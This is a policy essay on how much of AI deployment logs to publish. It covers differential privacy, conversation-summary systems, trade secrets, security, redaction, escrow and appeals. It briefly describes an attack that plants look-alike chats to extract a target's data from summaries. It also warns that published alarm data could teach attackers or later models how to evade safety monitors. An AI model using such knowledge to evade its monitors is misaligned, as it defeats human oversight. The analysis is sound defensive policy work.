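The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε protects her better. If each person adds at most one to a count, the bank can meet the guarantee by adding to that count a random number from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε.

- At ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2.
- The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.
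- A true count of 500 might come out as 497 or 504, and the error is 6 or less about 95% of the time.
- Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no published figure is more than 1.65 times as likely with the woman in the data as without her.

An error of three hardly matters in a count of 500. The bank would also struggle to pass off a large misstatement as noise, at least to an auditor who has seen the true count, because correctly added noise would change the count by 20 or more only about once in 22,000 releases.

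The bank has to count customers rather than conversations, because if one customer could add 40 conversations to the total, the noise would have to be 40 times as large. It can't keep publishing the same count with fresh noise either. Averaging a hundred such figures would reduce the typical error to about 0.3, which is small enough to reveal the true number. Privacy loss also accumulates, so a hundred releases at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 50, which provides almost no guarantee of privacy.

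Noise can't protect a transcript in this way. The transcript in which the woman describes her divorce has zero chance of appearing unless she is in the data, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality. Software could replace words at random until the guarantee held, but then nobody could tell what the chatbot had advised. Differential privacy can therefore help people find out whether a bank often gives bad advice, but not whether a manager altered one answer.

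### Summaries of private conversations

Anthropic has used a system called Clio since 2024 to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system drops groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

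These steps make leaks less likely but don't mathematically guarantee privacy. *Cliopatra*, a 2026 paper, describes an attack on this kind of system and tests it on invented medical chats. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's so that the system groups them with hers and includes her details in the group's summary. An attacker who knew only the target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover her medical history in 39% of cases.

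Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, offers a privacy guarantee when it summarizes conversations. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it picks keywords for each group. A model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. Anything that only a few people mentioned tends to disappear from the summary.

Both systems could tell the public what a government department's staff ask a chatbot to do. But the department would be running the software on its own records, and if someone removed the embarrassing conversations first, the summary would still look normal. An auditor would have to check the summary against the original log.

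### Trade secrets

A log can reveal a company's instructions to its model, which may have taken months to refine. It can also show the model's reasoning, and its tool calls may show which data the company buys and the order in which its software checks them. Logs can also contain customers' secrets, such as an unreleased design that an engineer pastes in.

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 ruling against a woman who said OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chatbot. The judge dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. Publishing a log discloses its contents far more widely, so it would also end protection for any trade secrets in it.

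Rivals can also use a log to train their own models. In a method called distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one, and may not need many of them. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

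AI developers go to considerable trouble to get rivals' model outputs. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This shows that outputs are valuable, but also that a determined rival can gather them even when logs are private. Publication would give rivals the most new material where customers never see the text, as with raw chains of thought. The objection is therefore strong against publishing thousands of complete reasoning transcripts from a leading model, but much weaker against publishing a mortgage chatbot's answers or the few dozen additional excerpts that OpenAI kept out of METR's report.

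A trade secret is sometimes also the evidence of harm. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot to favour the mortgages with the highest profit margin. The bank would call this instruction its sales strategy, but it would also be the reason a customer got bad advice.

Courts have disagreed about whether trade secrecy can keep people from learning how an automated system scored them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, although its maker kept secret how it weighed the factors. Eric Loomis, who was challenging his sentence, could check the answers that went into his score but not the calculation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the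 system had actually used her data. A company that claims a trade secret in such a case must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The European rule is better because a company can no longer defeat a complaint just by claiming secrecy. It also does the company little harm, since the judge who sees its secrets is not a competitor.

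AI developers have raised the same objection to outside evaluators. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, mentions a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. Some developers apparently accept the risk.

### Security

Logs of AI agents often contain credentials, such as the passwords and keys that the agents use to reach other software. Many people already publish credentials carelessly. GitGuardian, a company that scans for them, found nearly 24 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2024. The AI agents that volunteers traced in 2026 had searched the web for credentials. Deployers can deal with this problem fairly easily, though, by scanning a log before release and cancelling any key they find. If they also replace their keys regularly,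 any key that the scan missed will eventually stop working.

Attackers can use a transcript of an agent breaking into a computer system as instructions until the system's owner fixes the weakness. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the owner privately, allowing a fixed time for the repair, often 90 days, and then publishing. The same practice would suit AI logs, and the deadline would prevent a company from citing a weakness as a reason to withhold logs years after repairing it.

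Delaying publication doesn't help with instructions for making a weapon, which will work just as well in ten years. The deployer could instead remove the instructions and publish the rest of the log, including the fact that the model complied. Readers would learn that the safeguards had failed, but not how to make the weapon. Cleared specialists could read the full text to judge how serious the failure was.

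Published records can also reveal how a company monitors its systems. If a log shows which of an agent's actions set off an alarm and which didn't, an attacker can work out what to avoid. For AI developers, published transcripts may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what monitors detect. Published test questions similarly lose their value because later models may have trained on them.

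A monitor that relies on a model's judgement of what looks suspicious is easier to evade for someone who has studied thousands of its past decisions. Security engineers traditionally hold that a good system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, apart from its keys. This principle holds for encryption but not for such a monitor. A company therefore has good grounds to withhold the alarm data from the public, but not the number of alarms or how many of them a person looked into.

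### What each way of releasing less still proves

Lawmakers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The options in the table differ mainly in what an outsider can still check.

| Method | What an outsider can verify | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only commitments | That a record produced later is the one the deployer committed to | Everything about the contents until someone produces a record |
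| Reveal selected records with proofs | That those records are unaltered | Whether the others give a different picture |
| Release after a delay | The full contents, eventually | Whether anything is wrong now |
| Deposit a copy in escrow (with a third party that releases it under set conditions) | That the deposited records will survive | The contents, until the conditions are met |
| Admit approved researchers to a secure reading room | The researchers can test the whole collection | Whether the researchers are right, since the public can't repeat their work |
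| Redact, with a reason for each gap | The visible text, and what kind of thing is missing | Whether the stated reasons are true |

Commitments reveal almost nothing private or secret, so there is little reason not to require them everywhere. They also make the other methods more trustworthy. For example, the bank could add a random number to each field of a log entry, hash each field separately, and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then reveal the model version, the chatbot's advice and the time of approval while keeping the customer's income hidden. A reader could confirm that the visible fields were original and that the hidden one was there from the start. An appeal judge could later ask for the income and check it against its hash.

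Delayed release works better for some secrets than for others. A security weakness may need to stay secret for three months and a pricing strategy for perhaps two years, but personal details need much longer. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, by which time most of the adults in them have died. A transcript released after 72 years would interest historians but would come too late to restrain the bank's manager.

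A deployer that has published commitments to its records can still destroy the records themselves. Escrow guards against this by keeping a second copy elsewhere, but that copy could be stolen. To reduce this risk, the bank could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among three organisations, so that any two of them would be needed to open it.

Secure reading rooms give researchers the most information for the least exposure, but the owner of the records shouldn't run the room. In the copyright case, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on its own laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested the change that caused the loss and had been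 storing their work on a temporary drive. It said they only needed to repeat the searches. Even if OpenAI is right, its engineers were able to interrupt its opponents' work. A university or statistics agency running the room would have had no stake in doing so.

Redaction works best when it replaces a detail with a description. "My ex-husband [name] stopped paying in [month]" still makes sense, whereas readers can't tell what a black bar hides. A bank could replace an income of £43,200 in a mortgage record with "£40,000 to £50,000", and readers could still judge whether the mortgage was affordable. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe what they redact from their safety documents. The ChatGPT logs from Washington State were useful despite their redactions.

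### The mortgage case, by audience

In Ojewale and colleagues' design, the fuller logs stay under stricter access than the audit trail. The same idea can extend to people outside the bank. In the case of the unsuitable mortgage, a reasonable law might give each audience the following:

| Audience | What it receives | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Her whole conversation, the instructions and model version behind it, the approval, and a proof that the record is original | Other customers' records |
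| The regulator | Everything, including the records of similar customers | Nothing is withheld |
| An appointed auditor | Records that she picks herself, and access to staff and systems | Customers' names, unless she needs them to trace a record |
| Researchers in a reading room | Transcripts without names, which they can search but not copy | The right to take out results that nobody has checked for personal details |
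| The public | Daily roots, the chatbot's instructions, a dated list of changes, counts with noise added, and the auditor's report | Transcripts, unless the customer agrees to a redacted version |

The customer and the auditor could still catch a softened answer or a flattering selection of conversations. If the bank had told the chatbot to favour profitable mortgages, a journalist could find that in the published instructions without seeing a transcript, though a bank that expects publication will probably word its instructions more carefully.

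Under this arrangement, the public couldn't browse the conversations and notice problems that nobody had thought to look for, which is one of the better arguments for full release. Researchers in the reading room could do some of this browsing. Customers who agreed to publish their own transcripts would also help, provided the bank removed the details of other people they had mentioned.

A government benefits office should publish more than the bank does. It has no competitors, so it can rarely claim a trade secret of its own, and its instructions to a model are close to public rules. But its claimants are often poorer and more vulnerable than the bank's customers, and they can't switch to another office if they dislike how it treats their data. Each claimant's file should go only to that claimant, the regulator and auditors. The office's staff also have some claim to privacy, so the public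 version could give the approving officer's rank, while the claimant and the regulator get the name.

### Who decides what to remove

The deployer has to make the first redactions because it knows what the records contain, but it shouldn't make the final decision. In the copyright case, OpenAI redacted less only because a judge had the power to order it to start again.

Freedom-of-information law offers a workable model. In the United States, a court can order an agency to list each passage it withheld and the legal reason, and the judge can read the passages in private. In Britain, a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. National security claims need reviewers cleared to read the material. In the United States, a panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals over classified records, and it has at least partly overruled the original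 agency in most cases.

Nobody could list 19 billion redactions one by one, so for large releases the appeal body could draw 500 at random and read the text behind them. If more than a few had no good reason, the deployer would have to redo the whole set at its own expense. The check should also look for names and details that the software failed to remove.

Three groups need a right to appeal. Readers and journalists should be able to challenge gaps in the published records, the deployer should be able to challenge an order to disclose, and the people whom the records describe should be able to object before publication. The right to object is of little use without notice, which neither AOL's users nor the ChatGPT users in the court's sample received. Notifying one claimant about one file is easy, but notifying millions of people is expensive, and many of them would be impossible to find.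 This is another reason to keep bulk transcripts in a reading room.

Personal details should stay hidden while an appeal against their release is pending, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. Trade secrets should get the same protection, but only for a short, fixed period. Without a deadline, a bank could keep its chatbot's instructions secret for years just by appealing.
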